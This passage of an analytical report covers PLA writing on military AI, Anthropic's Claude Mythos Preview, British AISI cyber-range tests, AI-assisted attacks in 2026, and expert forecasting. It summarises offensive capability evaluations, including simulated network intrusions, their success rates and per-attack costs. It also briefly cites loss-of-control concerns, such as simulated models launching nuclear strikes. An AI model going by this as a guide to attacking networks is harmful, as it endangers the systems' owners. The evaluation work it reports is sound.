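A simpler method can cover far more text. Lim (2026), in *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, searched the full text of more than 145,000 PLA Daily articles from January 2018 to June 2026. Lim used Chinese terms for AI, command and party control to select about 57,000 of them, then identified themes using combinations of keywords and nearby phrases. An article counted as affirming human authority if it explicitly gave a commander the final decision or responsibility for it, in phrases such as "the commander decides" or "human-in-the-loop."

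| PLA Daily articles | 2018 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentioning AI, intelligentization or unmanned systems | 967 | 2,513 | 2.6 times |
| Affirming the commander's final authority over AI | 45 | 153 | 3.4 times |
| Second row as a share of the first | 4.7% | 6.1% | 1.3 times |

The share is low partly because many articles about AI have nothing to do with command. The number of articles linking AI to command roughly tripled over the same period, which accounts for most of the increase in reassurances. In those articles, writers affirmed human authority at only a slightly higher rate than before. Even so, the newspaper kept affirming human authority as it grew more enthusiastic about AI.

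Keyword counts can't show whether writers believe what they write or are repeating phrases their editors expect, and they can miss writers who make the same point in unusual words. PLA Daily publishes nothing without official authorization, so Lim treats the counts as evidence of the institution's public position and makes no claim about what individual officers believe.

Lim found almost no support in PLA Daily for replacing commanders with AI, yet Takagi found writers in the same newspaper who expected AI to outperform most commanders. Both findings can be right. A writer can expect a machine to plan better than a general and still want the general to decide, since only a person can take responsibility for a war.

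About 340 of the newspaper's articles connected AI with data problems, such as skewed training sets. Separately, the number of articles mentioning fabricated data rose from 6 in all of 2025 to 24 in the first half of 2026. Xi Jinping's purges of senior officers give their subordinates a reason to report only good news, which would corrupt the records that some military AI learns from. Lim found no article that made this connection. PLA writers may not have noticed the problem, or they may not be free to mention it.

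### What specialists worry about

CSET's *Chinese Perspectives on AI and Future Military Capabilities* reviews 58 journal articles published from 2016 to 2020 by PLA officers, defense engineers and academics. These specialists expected AI to improve the detection and targeting of enemy forces, but feared it would make miscalculation and escalation more likely. They also tended to overestimate American military AI, sometimes relying on outdated or inaccurate projections. CSET compares this overestimation to Cold War fears of a "missile gap."

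In *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, a later CSET study, Bresnick (2024) read 130 articles and concentrated on the 59, from 2020 to 2022, that discussed obstacles to military AI. Because those 59 were selected for discussing obstacles, their share of the 130 articles, 45%, better indicates how common such discussion was. PLA authors wrote 20 of the 59 and defense industry authors wrote 16.

Many of their worries were concrete. Authors from the Dalian Naval Academy complained that some military data existed only on paper. Others noted that China had not fought a war in more than four decades and that its exercises were a poor substitute for combat data. Open criticism of the PLA can harm a career, so Bresnick also treated recommendations for improvement as signs of weakness. This approach may make the authors seem more worried than they were.

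*The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026), from the American research organization RAND, reviewed more than 100 journal articles, news stories and commentaries from January 2024 to July 2025. Many dealt with the "kill chain," the steps from finding a target to striking it. Writers worried about scarce data, officers who didn't understand AI, hallucinations and enemy deception. They also warned of "information cocoons," in which a commander sees only the explanations that an AI system offers. The RAND team found only concepts for using AI to speed up decisions or coordinate groups of machines, but it did find reports of PLA units using AI to manage logistics data.

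*The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* (2025) comes closest to measuring the influence of a demonstration. It covers 140 Chinese articles from 1988 to 2022, and the most cited and most downloaded of them is about AlphaGo's technical principles and military potential. Citations show that other scholars noticed an article, though they may not have agreed with it.

The same collection points at least as strongly to American policy. Ninety of the articles mention the United States, which is named more often than all other countries combined. Interest in military AI rose sharply in 2015 and 2016, after the Pentagon announced the Third Offset and around the time of AlphaGo's victory. The earliest article, from 1988, nine years before Deep Blue beat Kasparov, discussed American progress on AI for management decisions and urged China to "have some sense of urgency."

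### Why the studies disagree

Researchers reached different conclusions about how much Chinese authors worry. *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* reports that caution was "rarely reflected" in the 140 articles it covers. Most of the authors Bresnick cites thought that new technology could destabilize relations between major powers. Wang and colleagues at RAND found little discussion of escalation or AI escaping human control. Much of this disagreement probably comes from how the researchers chose their texts.

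| Study | Texts | How the researchers chose them |
|---|---|---|
| *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* | 140 journal articles | "Intelligent" and "military" both in the title |
| Bresnick | 130 journal articles, 59 of them in detail | AI or machine learning paired with terms such as "weapon," "deterrence" or "strategic stability" |
| Wang and colleagues | More than 100 articles | 16 journals, many of them technical, plus keyword searches of news media |
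| Takagi | About 370 newspaper articles | Every military theory article in PLA Daily in 2023 |

A search for "strategic stability" will find authors who worry about it, while authors in *Control Theory and Applications* or *Tactical Missile Technology* have little reason to discuss how wars start. Requiring "intelligent" and "military" in the title probably favors advocates of intelligentized warfare. Takagi's sample is the least prone to this selection bias because he took everything in one category. He found many articles that warned of unintended first strikes, escalation and loss of control over weapons.

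The RAND review includes an example of the worry it found to be rare. Scholars at China's National University of Defense Technology warned that autonomous weapons might start an arms race and make a "hegemonic country" quicker to use force abroad. But they were thinking mainly of American weapons, whose dangers are easier for a PLA author to discuss than those of Chinese weapons.

### A close reading of one article on AGI

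On January 21, 2025, during the period RAND reviewed, PLA Daily published a full-page article on artificial general intelligence (AGI) and war. One of its two authors, Hu Xiaofeng of the PLA's National Defense University, designed the PLA's first large computer wargaming system and co-wrote the much-cited article on AlphaGo. In 2016, Hu wrote that the PLA couldn't be "eager for quick success" but couldn't stay idle either, because an army that fell behind in AI might never be able to catch up.

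Nine years later, Hu and his co-author, Rong Ming, expected AGI to change war far more than mechanization or information technology had. Much of their article is about the risks. Better intelligence might prevent some wars caused by miscalculation, but it could also make leaders overconfident. If AI gives attackers an advantage, striking first may be the best defense, which makes war more likely. Countries might also rush immature weapons into use.

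They supported these warnings with Western research, including an experiment in which language models suddenly launched nuclear attacks in a simulated crisis. The Council on Foreign Relations article criticized this kind of test as unrealistic. They also cited Geoffrey Hinton's remark that he had never seen something more intelligent controlled by something less intelligent. Evidence of AI's failures mattered to them as well as evidence of its successes. They wanted the PLA to embrace AGI boldly but cautiously, with AI under human control and "aligned" to human values.

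The article shows that a prominent PLA strategist could discuss loss of control in the military's own newspaper, but not that commanders shared the concern. No visible series of articles followed it.

### What the PLA tried to buy

Procurement requests, unlike newspapers and journals, show what military units intended to buy. Probasco and colleagues used keywords and a language model to find more than 9,000 AI-related requests in a larger set of PLA procurement documents. The model also translated the requests, and the researchers then read a large subset.

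Many of the requests concerned specific technical problems, such as recognizing submarines from sonar data, predicting fog at sea or helping missiles tell targets from background clutter. Others were more ambitious. One was for a system to control more than 80 airborne craft at once over distances of more than 200 miles, and another was for software to predict how political events would develop. None was for a major weapons system.

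Probasco and colleagues did not count the requests by task, since many were vague or covered several tasks, so the collection can't show how much of the PLA's interest was in planning and command. It also can't show whether any of the products worked. The original documents are no longer online and the study doesn't cite them individually, so the study is hard for outsiders to check.

Drawing on procurement records, Probasco and colleagues write that the PLA sees decision-support software as a way to compensate for weaknesses in its officer corps. Lim sees a contradiction between this and PLA Daily's insistence that experienced commanders are irreplaceable. But software that recommends options to a weak officer still leaves the decision to that officer. Purchase requests also rarely reveal a motive, and later in their study Probasco and colleagues say only that compensating for weak officers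 "may" be one reason for the PLA's interest.

### Was the PLA carried away?

Some PLA writers were clearly impressed by the demonstrations, including those who drew conclusions about the battlefield from AI's performance on the bar exam. But doubts about AI appear in both PLA Daily and the journals, often alongside enthusiasm, and much of the urgency came from comparisons with the United States. When a PLA Daily commentary called for faster adoption of AI in 2026, it cited an actual war, the campaign against Iran, as Liu reported in *Iran war shows ‘strategic value’ of AI for China’s military*.

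None of these studies counted how often Chinese authors base their claims on a demonstration. Someone could do this with Lim's collection by searching it for AlphaGo, ChatGPT and DeepSeek, then having readers record what each article concludes and whether it mentions the limits of the demonstration.

There seems to be no comparable collection of American military writing about AI demonstrations, so it is hard to say whether the PLA is more easily impressed than the Pentagon. The Chinese paper *美国国防人工智能战略的主题挖掘与演化特征分析* ("Topics and evolution of the US defense AI strategy") applies text mining to US defense AI strategy documents from 2018 to 2022, but official strategies are closer to the authorized language of PLA Daily than to writing in which specialists express doubts.

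A better comparison is possible because American officers publish in professional journals and write theses that anyone can read. Researchers have already run a computer analysis of every thesis in the repository of one elite American military school. Without a similar study of American military writing about AI demonstrations, readers are comparing thousands of Chinese texts with a few American speeches. Takagi points out that high hopes for AI are not unique to the PLA, citing Robert Work's 2017 suggestion that AI might change the nature of war. A Chinese analyst who collected only such remarks could easily conclude that the Pentagon expected too much of AI.

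## Claude Mythos, combat use and talk of superintelligence in 2026

In 2026 observers could see AI do consequential work outside contests. One model found flaws in software that banks and governments depend on, and American forces reportedly used AI in a war against Iran. Real use avoids some problems of staged tests because no organizer picks the opponent or the rules. But no one can rerun the war without AI, so it is hard to tell how much difference the AI made.

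### What Anthropic announced

On April 7, Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious software flaws that the developers didn't know about. One had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another had survived for 16 years in a line of video software that automated testing tools had run five million times without detecting it. Anthropic wrote that AI models could now outdo "all but the most skilled humans" at finding such flaws. It also predicted that such abilities would soon spread, perhaps to people who wouldn't use them safely.

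Anthropic withheld the model from public release and gave it to partners such as Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase to find and fix flaws in their own systems, promising up to $100 million in usage credits. The programmer Simon Willison agreed with the restriction in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026).

People might not believe Anthropic's claim without details, but the details would help attackers. A navy that has learned to find enemy submarines has the same problem. *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point for AI*, Goldstein's article for the Council on Foreign Relations, reports that 99% of the flaws still had no fix when Anthropic made its announcement.

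For many of these flaws, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters computed from a document. Nobody can reconstruct the document from the string. Once a fix is available, Anthropic can release the document, and anyone can recompute the hash to confirm that the same text existed in April. Governments could use this method for some of their secret claims. But a hash can't show how many false alarms the model raised or how much human help it had.

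### What the British tests measured

The best independent evidence from April came from Britain's AISI. In one set of tests, the model had to retrieve text hidden in a deliberately vulnerable system. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time at the expert level, where no model had succeeded before April 2025.

AISI's simulated attack on a corporate network, called The Last Ones, would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, a moderate improvement on the 16 averaged by the next-best model, Claude Opus 4.6. It also completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts, which no earlier model had done. An official who heard only about the completed attacks would have had more reason for alarm than one who heard only the averages.

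In May, AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*).

| Simulated network | Version tested in April | Version tested in May |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Completed in 3 of 10 attempts | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower, which includes industrial equipment | Not completed | 3 of 10 |

Ten attempts is a small sample, so 3 successes are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. If the two versions were equally good at The Last Ones, a gap this large would still appear by chance more than a third of the time. The result on Cooling Tower, which no model had completed before, makes a real improvement more likely.

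AISI's testers gave Mythos Preview access to simulated networks and told it to attack. The networks had no defenders or defensive software, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems once it was inside, but said it couldn't tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. AISI planned to add defenders to later tests.

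Cost also affects who could use such a model. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt, which would cost between $2,500 and $12,500 at Anthropic's undiscounted prices for partners, depending on how many tokens the model read and wrote. With 3 successes in 10, each complete attack would cost up to $42,000. In April, an attacker who could hire a skilled person for 20 hours might not have saved any money by using Mythos. But an attacker can run many copies of a model at once and doesn't need to know any skilled people.

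### Officials and security practitioners

Officials in several countries met with banks to assess the danger, and by early May the White House was considering rules for releasing new models, according to Reuters' *Fears of unfettered hacking spurred by Anthropic's Mythos AI model overstated*. Bank staff were already fixing scores of weaknesses.

The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, but other parts of the US government wanted access to Mythos, and the National Security Agency (NSA), which is part of the Pentagon, reportedly used it. The label came out of a contract dispute over surveillance and autonomous weapons, so it is hardly evidence of what officials thought of Mythos's abilities. The NSA's reported use is better evidence, because the agency has its own experts on software flaws and the Pentagon's label gave it a reason to avoid the model.

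Goldstein made the boldest strategic claims. He wrote that the balance between attack and defense had "fundamentally changed," that critical infrastructure everywhere was in more danger, and that attempts to stop the technology from spreading would probably fail. His article also shows how technical claims can become exaggerated when retold for a new audience. Anthropic had attributed the model's skill at finding flaws to its general strength in coding and reasoning, but Goldstein wrote that Mythos had "independently developed" an attack capability. He also gave the age of a flaw in OpenBSD, 27 years, as the age of the operating system itself.

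Many people who fix software flaws for a living were calmer. Isaac Evans, who runs the software security company Semgrep, told Reuters in May that Mythos was "a real technical advance" but described a large communication gap between practitioners and policymakers. A researcher with early access to the model said that AI had been finding more bugs than people could deal with "for months if not years." The hard part was checking which flaws were real, deciding which mattered most, and fixing them without breaking anything. The researcher conceded that Mythos found more flaws with less detailed instructions, so less skilled people could now do this work.

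Cynthia Kaiser, a former FBI cybersecurity official, pointed out that criminals could already lock up a victim's computers for ransom in under an hour, and that most threats didn't involve AI. Google had just reported the first major criminal group known to have used AI to find a new flaw, which the group planned to exploit on a large scale.

Almost everyone in this argument stood to gain from it. Anthropic gained stature from the alarm, Evans sells security software, and Goldstein disclosed that he advises a firm that invests in cybersecurity. These interests are a reason to check their predictions against what happened next.

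### The attacks of autumn 2026

On November 24, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. The attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not novel, and the NCSC thought good security practice would have prevented nearly all those it had seen.

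Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorized access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble*. That is about 52 a day, up from fewer than 7. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI, but the count also includes breaches that don't. On December 5, the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, according to Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks*.

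The evidence doesn't link these attacks to Mythos, so they don't appear to be the disaster that Anthropic had warned about. The NCSC described attackers who combined automated tools with cheap open models, or who bought illicitly resold access to other models. Anthropic had limited Mythos Preview to selected organizations, and in October it opened its strongest models, including a later Mythos, to security professionals who passed its checks. Resold access could include any company's models, so the NCSC's description doesn't completely rule out Anthropic's.

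US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent blamed "dangerous" Chinese models for cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Chinese companies such as DeepSeek publish strong open models, so his claim fits the NCSC's description. But Bessent made the remark while arguing that American labs had to keep their lead, and he gave no figures.

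| Claim in April or May | Evidence by early December |
|---|---|
| These abilities will soon spread (Anthropic) | Mostly right. Attackers had useful AI tools by autumn, though these may have been weaker than Mythos |
| Attempts to contain the technology will probably fail (Goldstein) | Right for AI hacking tools in general |
| It will be much easier for non-state groups to take down critical infrastructure (AI researcher Dan Hendrycks, quoted by Goldstein) | Open. The FBI warned of targeting, which is not the same as taking systems down |
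| Access to a model like Mythos won't immediately make new kinds of attack possible (practitioners quoted by Reuters) | Right, judging by the NCSC's report |
| Fears that Mythos would greatly increase hacking look overstated (Reuters) | Right about Mythos in its first month, but a poor guide to AI-assisted attacks by autumn |

The practitioners were right about the kind of attack, and the worried officials were right that there would soon be many more attacks. More attempts can do serious harm even without new techniques. If each attempt on a company has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 10% with ten attempts and more than 99% with 500. Real attempts aren't independent, because a patched system resists the same attack every time, which is why the NCSC's advice about ordinary security still works.

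### AI in the Iran war

Military planners usually take wars more seriously than demonstrations. The 1991 Gulf War did much to persuade Chinese officers that precision weapons and information networks had changed warfare. In April 2026, a PLA Daily commentary described the campaign against Iran as a similar turning point for AI and called for the PLA to adopt the technology faster.

Some objections to earlier demonstrations don't apply to the war. Iran was a real opponent that wanted to hide and deceive, and American forces didn't have perfect information. If AI tools helped under those conditions, their performance is much better evidence of how useful AI is in war than a win at Go.

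The lopsided campaign against Iran in 2026 is still weak evidence of how much AI contributed. The United States had far better aircraft, sensors and munitions than Iran, and these could explain the result without AI. In 1991, a coalition led by the United States won a similarly lopsided air campaign against Iraq without modern AI. The military that used AI in 2026 and the companies that supplied it know the most about its role, but both have reasons to describe it favorably. PLA writers who already wanted more money for AI had a similar reason to accept those descriptions.

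The number of targets that AI finds can also be misleading. Suppose that analysts find 100 targets a day and the available aircraft can strike 120. Software that triples the number of targets found will increase strikes by only 20%, from 100 to 120. If reviewers have a total of 20 hours a day, they can spend 12 minutes on each of 100 targets but only 4 minutes on each of 300. An army could then report finding targets three times as fast while its reviewers catch fewer mistakes. The security researchers made a similar point about Mythos, which found flaws faster than anyone could fix them.

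Paul Damchik, the Army intelligence adviser, judged in November that AI had proved itself at recognizing targets but not at analysis. His assessment supports the conclusion that AI had sped up one step in a long process, while people still had to work out what the enemy was doing and how to respond. That is a narrower conclusion than the PLA Daily commentary's.

The Pentagon's main AI system for command and intelligence is the Maven Smart System, built by the American company Palantir. According to Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, its use and funding rose sharply in 2026, largely because Pentagon leaders had ordered the services to make it a permanent program. This growth is therefore better evidence of what the leaders believed than of how well the software worked. In November the Pentagon wouldn't confirm who was running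 the Maven program. A former military official told Vincent that such secrecy raised the risk of someone misusing AI.

### OpenAI's view of international security

In February 2026, before the Iran war and the Mythos announcement, OpenAI published its own account of what AI would mean for relations between states. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with senior national security figures. It calls for AI labs to supply governments with technical knowledge, as nuclear scientists did in the Cold War, and for officials to get more direct experience of AI. Both recommendations would benefit OpenAI, though they might also be sound.

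Pruet and colleagues argued from AlphaGo and the systems before it that deep learning will solve any challenge where success can be measured, given enough computing power and data. Measurability is a better test than Ilachinski's, which was whether a problem is easier than Go. It fits both AI's success at mathematics and the doubts about campaign planning, where success is much harder to measure.

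A second, more speculative lesson was that researchers can recast a great many problems that people solve by thinking so that deep learning can handle them. Pruet and colleagues acknowledged that progress so far had favored problems with clear right and wrong answers. One open question they listed was what would let AI surpass people at devising strategy. They also wrote that AI had not yet changed the foundations of national power, either because it wasn't capable enough or because nobody had worked out how to use it.

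In their most striking example, they asked readers to imagine that AI makes research on undersea sensing ten times faster from 2030. By 2040 the field would have made a century of progress, and navies could find submarines that their designers expected to stay hidden into the 2080s. This would be alarming because nuclear deterrence depends partly on those submarines.

This example depends on the tenfold figure. Suppose that half the time spent developing a sensor goes to building equipment and testing it at sea, which AI can't speed up. If AI makes the other half ten times faster, a project that used to take 10 years takes 5.5. Overall progress is then about 1.8 times faster, and the navy gets 18 years' worth of progress by 2040 instead of 100. That would still upset plans for a submarine meant to last decades. Pruet and colleagues presented the scenario as an illustration and did not forecast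 when such a speedup might come.

The interviews are in some ways more informative than the scenarios. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, described leaders torn between claims that AI will end the human race and claims that it "can't add 4 digit numbers." One unnamed expert blamed "a visceral belief gap," meaning that officials had the facts but didn't feel how much they mattered. Richard Danzig, a former Navy secretary, compared a military that can't absorb AI to a guest at a feast whose jaw is wired shut. He thought AI's military effect would depend mostly on how well the armed forces absorbed it.

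### What mathematicians made of the proofs

The Navier–Stokes proof in September soon provided good evidence for OpenAI's claim about problems where success can be measured. About 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours, equal to about 100 years of continuous work by a single agent, to produce a result that a computer could check.

Mathematicians accepted that the proof was correct but argued about where the idea came from. Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work, according to Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"*. On November 20, Buckmaster and Alpöge released their own proof, which Terence Tao described in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity* (2026). They made heavy use of AI to prove that the equations can break down even without an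 outside force acting on the fluid.

The lesson for defense research depends on who found the method. If the agents found it themselves, AI can replace some of the most creative work of leading experts, but if they followed a human lead, AI mainly helps experts finish faster. A proof checker can't settle the dispute because it only checks whether an argument is valid, not who thought of it.

Other results from the same autumn make the first possibility more plausible. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reports that the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz said an AI had invented a completely new construction to prove the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous problem about the limits of efficient computation. In November three computer scientists published a fast method for finding the cheapest way to connect a network, and wrote that its main ideas were "entirely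 generated by AI." Aaronson wrote that this way of working had become standard. He had almost forgotten one AI-assisted result within days, though it would have been among the best of 2025.

### The Super Intelligence Office

On September 29, three weeks after the Navier–Stokes proof, President Trump's order *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026) directed federal agencies to say "super intelligence," or SI, instead of "artificial intelligence." In response, the Pentagon renamed its Chief Digital and AI Office the Super Intelligence Office on November 13.

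Officials did not mention mathematics in the explanations cited here, so these don't support the link to the proof that the timing suggests. Trump said on December 4 that the technology was "not artificial, it's super," and called the new term "much more accurate" (Giella, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, 2026). Cameron Stanley, who runs the Pentagon office, said it had "moved beyond experimental prototypes" and would pursue military superiority (Newsroom America, *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office*, 2026). Vincent reports that the president and his staff also presented the name as a commitment to developing the technology faster to counter rivals.

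AI developers use "superintelligence" differently, to describe a future system and often a danger. One company founder told Giella that superintelligence "surpasses the best human minds across virtually every field," which is close to the word's usual meaning. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, recently warned that superintelligence was coming soon and that people might not be able to control AI that improved itself without limits.

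Trump's order gives "super intelligence" a much wider meaning. It applies the term to the technologies that existing law calls artificial intelligence, according to Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026). The existing law covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people set, which would arguably include Deep Blue. The order also gave Trump's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition, according to Stanciuc's *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (2026).

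Terrill (2026), in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon*, reported that some experts found the term "more aspirational than accurate." The new name is poor evidence that the Pentagon believes it has superintelligence in the developers' sense. The department changed its website, but it would presumably have changed its programs and contracts too if it believed it had such systems, and those continued as before.

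### The US–China talks

Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in late September and agreed to hold regular talks on AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House said the two sides had also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", according to Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. China's list of results, published on its military's website as *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), calls the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and doesn't use the term "super intelligence". Otherwise the two accounts of the dialogue match closely. Berkowitz noted that nobody had explained which incidents would be serious enough to report through the channel.

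They met again in Shenzhen in November. According to *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026), Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails," while China's account referred to keeping AI "always under human control." Bessent went further, saying the leaders agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" (AsiaOne). In the same interview, he described the agreement as covering only "major" military operations.

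Those two versions would have very different effects on a missile-defense system that fires automatically at an incoming rocket. Such a system makes a military decision, so the first version would require a person to take part. The second would probably not restrict it. Neither version specifies whether a person must choose each target or only approve the start of an operation. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government had explained how the agreement would work.

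The agreement is even harder to interpret because "superintelligence" can be read in more than one way. Under Trump's order, the term includes all the AI that either military already uses, so Bessent's first version would be a major restriction. If a Chinese negotiator understood the term as AI developers do, the same wording would restrict only systems that nobody has built yet.

On November 16, three days before the leaders met, the U.S. Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centers abroad. Such rules cost American companies sales, so they are stronger evidence that Washington thinks AI will affect the balance of power than the new vocabulary is.

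## Surveys, scored forecasts and experiments on beliefs

Export rules and contracts are only indirect evidence of what officials believe. Researchers have also asked people directly what they expect from AI, and enough time has passed to check many of the resulting forecasts. There is more of this evidence for AI researchers and skilled forecasters than for people in government.

### AI researchers' dates for human-level AI

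Writers who said that AlphaGo won years earlier than expected cited no survey of specialists. But since 2016, AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run large surveys of researchers who publish at top AI venues about AI in general. In one question, respondents estimate when there will be a 50% chance that unaided machines can do every task better than people.

| Survey | Researchers | Year with a 50% chance |
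|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 or 2060 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 |

The 2016 date comes from AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, which gives 2059 for the 2022 survey. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace and colleagues, 2025) puts the 2023 date 13 years earlier than the 2022 one, which implies 2060 for the 2022 survey.

The date barely moved between 2016 and 2022, although AlphaStar and AlphaFold 2 appeared in those years. It then moved by 13 years between a survey before ChatGPT's launch and one after it. This suggests that chatbots changed researchers' minds more than the earlier landmarks had. But each survey had different respondents, and the dates alone can't show what persuaded them.

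The exact years deserve little weight. When Grace and colleagues asked instead when every occupation would be fully automatable, the answer was 2116, compared with 2164 in the 2022 survey. That is 69 years later than the date for machines doing every task better than people, although such machines should also be able to do every job. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) uses this gap to illustrate how strongly wording affects expert surveys. The gap is about five times as large as the change in the answer about tasks between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Both dates moved earlier, though, so the direction of the change is more trustworthy than either date.

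People's definitions of intelligence also change after a demonstration. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* describes the "AI effect," in which people stop regarding an ability as intelligence once a computer has it, as happened with chess and Go. Someone who raises their standard after each success can keep expecting human-level AI to be 30 years away, however fast AI improves.

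A question about one specific achievement leaves less room for this. AI Impacts surveyed researchers again in December 2024 and reported the results in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The median respondent expected AI to solve an open mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems around 2054. OpenAI's agents solved one, Navier–Stokes, in September 2026, about 28 years earlier than the median forecast.

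Researchers' expectations also depend on where they work. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. Academics were more skeptical than researchers at leading AI companies that it would cause explosive growth. Company researchers can see unreleased systems, but their employers also profit from high expectations, and the interviews can't separate these two influences.

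### AI experts and superforecasters

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament for 169 superforecasters and experts in various fields. Superforecasters have an unusually good record of predicting geopolitical events, but most are not AI specialists, so comparing them with AI experts helps show how far general forecasting skill can make up for technical knowledge. Thirty-eight of the tournament's 172 questions now have answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probabilities each group gave to the AI results that later occurred.

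| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Multiplying each group's four probabilities gives about 1 in 500 for the experts and 1 in 32,000 for the superforecasters. If the four results were independent, they would favor the experts' view of AI by about 65 to 1. But all four resulted from the rapid improvement of language models, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than four. The average probabilities, 24.6% for the experts and 9.7% for the superforecasters, favor the experts by only about 2.5 to 1.

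The experts' lead may also reflect experts' optimism about their own fields. On climate technology, experts did worse than superforecasters. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters in both failed to beat a simple formula that extended current trends.

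Forecasters who did well on the short-term questions did not share a particular view of the long-term danger from AI. A good record of predicting benchmark results is therefore little reason to trust someone's opinion about the end of the century.

FRI now also runs a regular panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Its *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that in late 2025 the median expert expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to reach 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. The five-year gap may overstate the forecasting error, because the set had only 15 problems and a score of 33% meant solving five. A comment posted with the results notes that four earlier models had already solved three between them.

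The panel answered questions again between April 20 and May 11, 2026, shortly after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. One question was about a measure from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR estimates the length of the longest software tasks a model can complete at least 80% of the time, measured in hours of a human expert's work. The best model was at 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that both groups expected about 3.5 hours by the end of the year. On May 8, while the survey was still open, METR estimated 3 hours and 6 minutes for Mythos.

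Many panelists had answered one question before, so FRI could also measure how far individuals changed their minds. For that question, they rated the impact AI would have by 2040 on a scale that puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9.

| Group | Average in summer 2025 | Average in spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 |
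| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 |

Superforecasters had expected the least progress on AI in the 2022 tournament, but they now changed their forecasts about twice as much as the experts did. By spring they expected some milestones sooner than the experts, including a model that could handle eight-hour tasks (2028, compared with 2030). Even so, after nine months of AI news, including the Mythos announcement, about three quarters of the participants were still within one level of their first answer.

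FRI defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms 90% of professionals on nearly all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming that happened, the median date for AGI was 2050. The overall chance of AGI by 2050 was therefore only 40% (0.8 × 0.5), and it didn't reach 50% until some time between 2050 and 2065.

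Small differences in wording have caused problems with this panel too. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* criticizes how FRI reported a question about progress by 2030. Panelists had estimated what percentage of the panel would eventually describe progress as "rapid," but FRI's text presented their answer as the probability of rapid progress. A forecaster who was certain that 20% of the panel would choose "rapid" would give the same answer, 20%, as one who saw a 20% chance that everybody would choose it.

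### Todd's scoring of 18 months of forecasts

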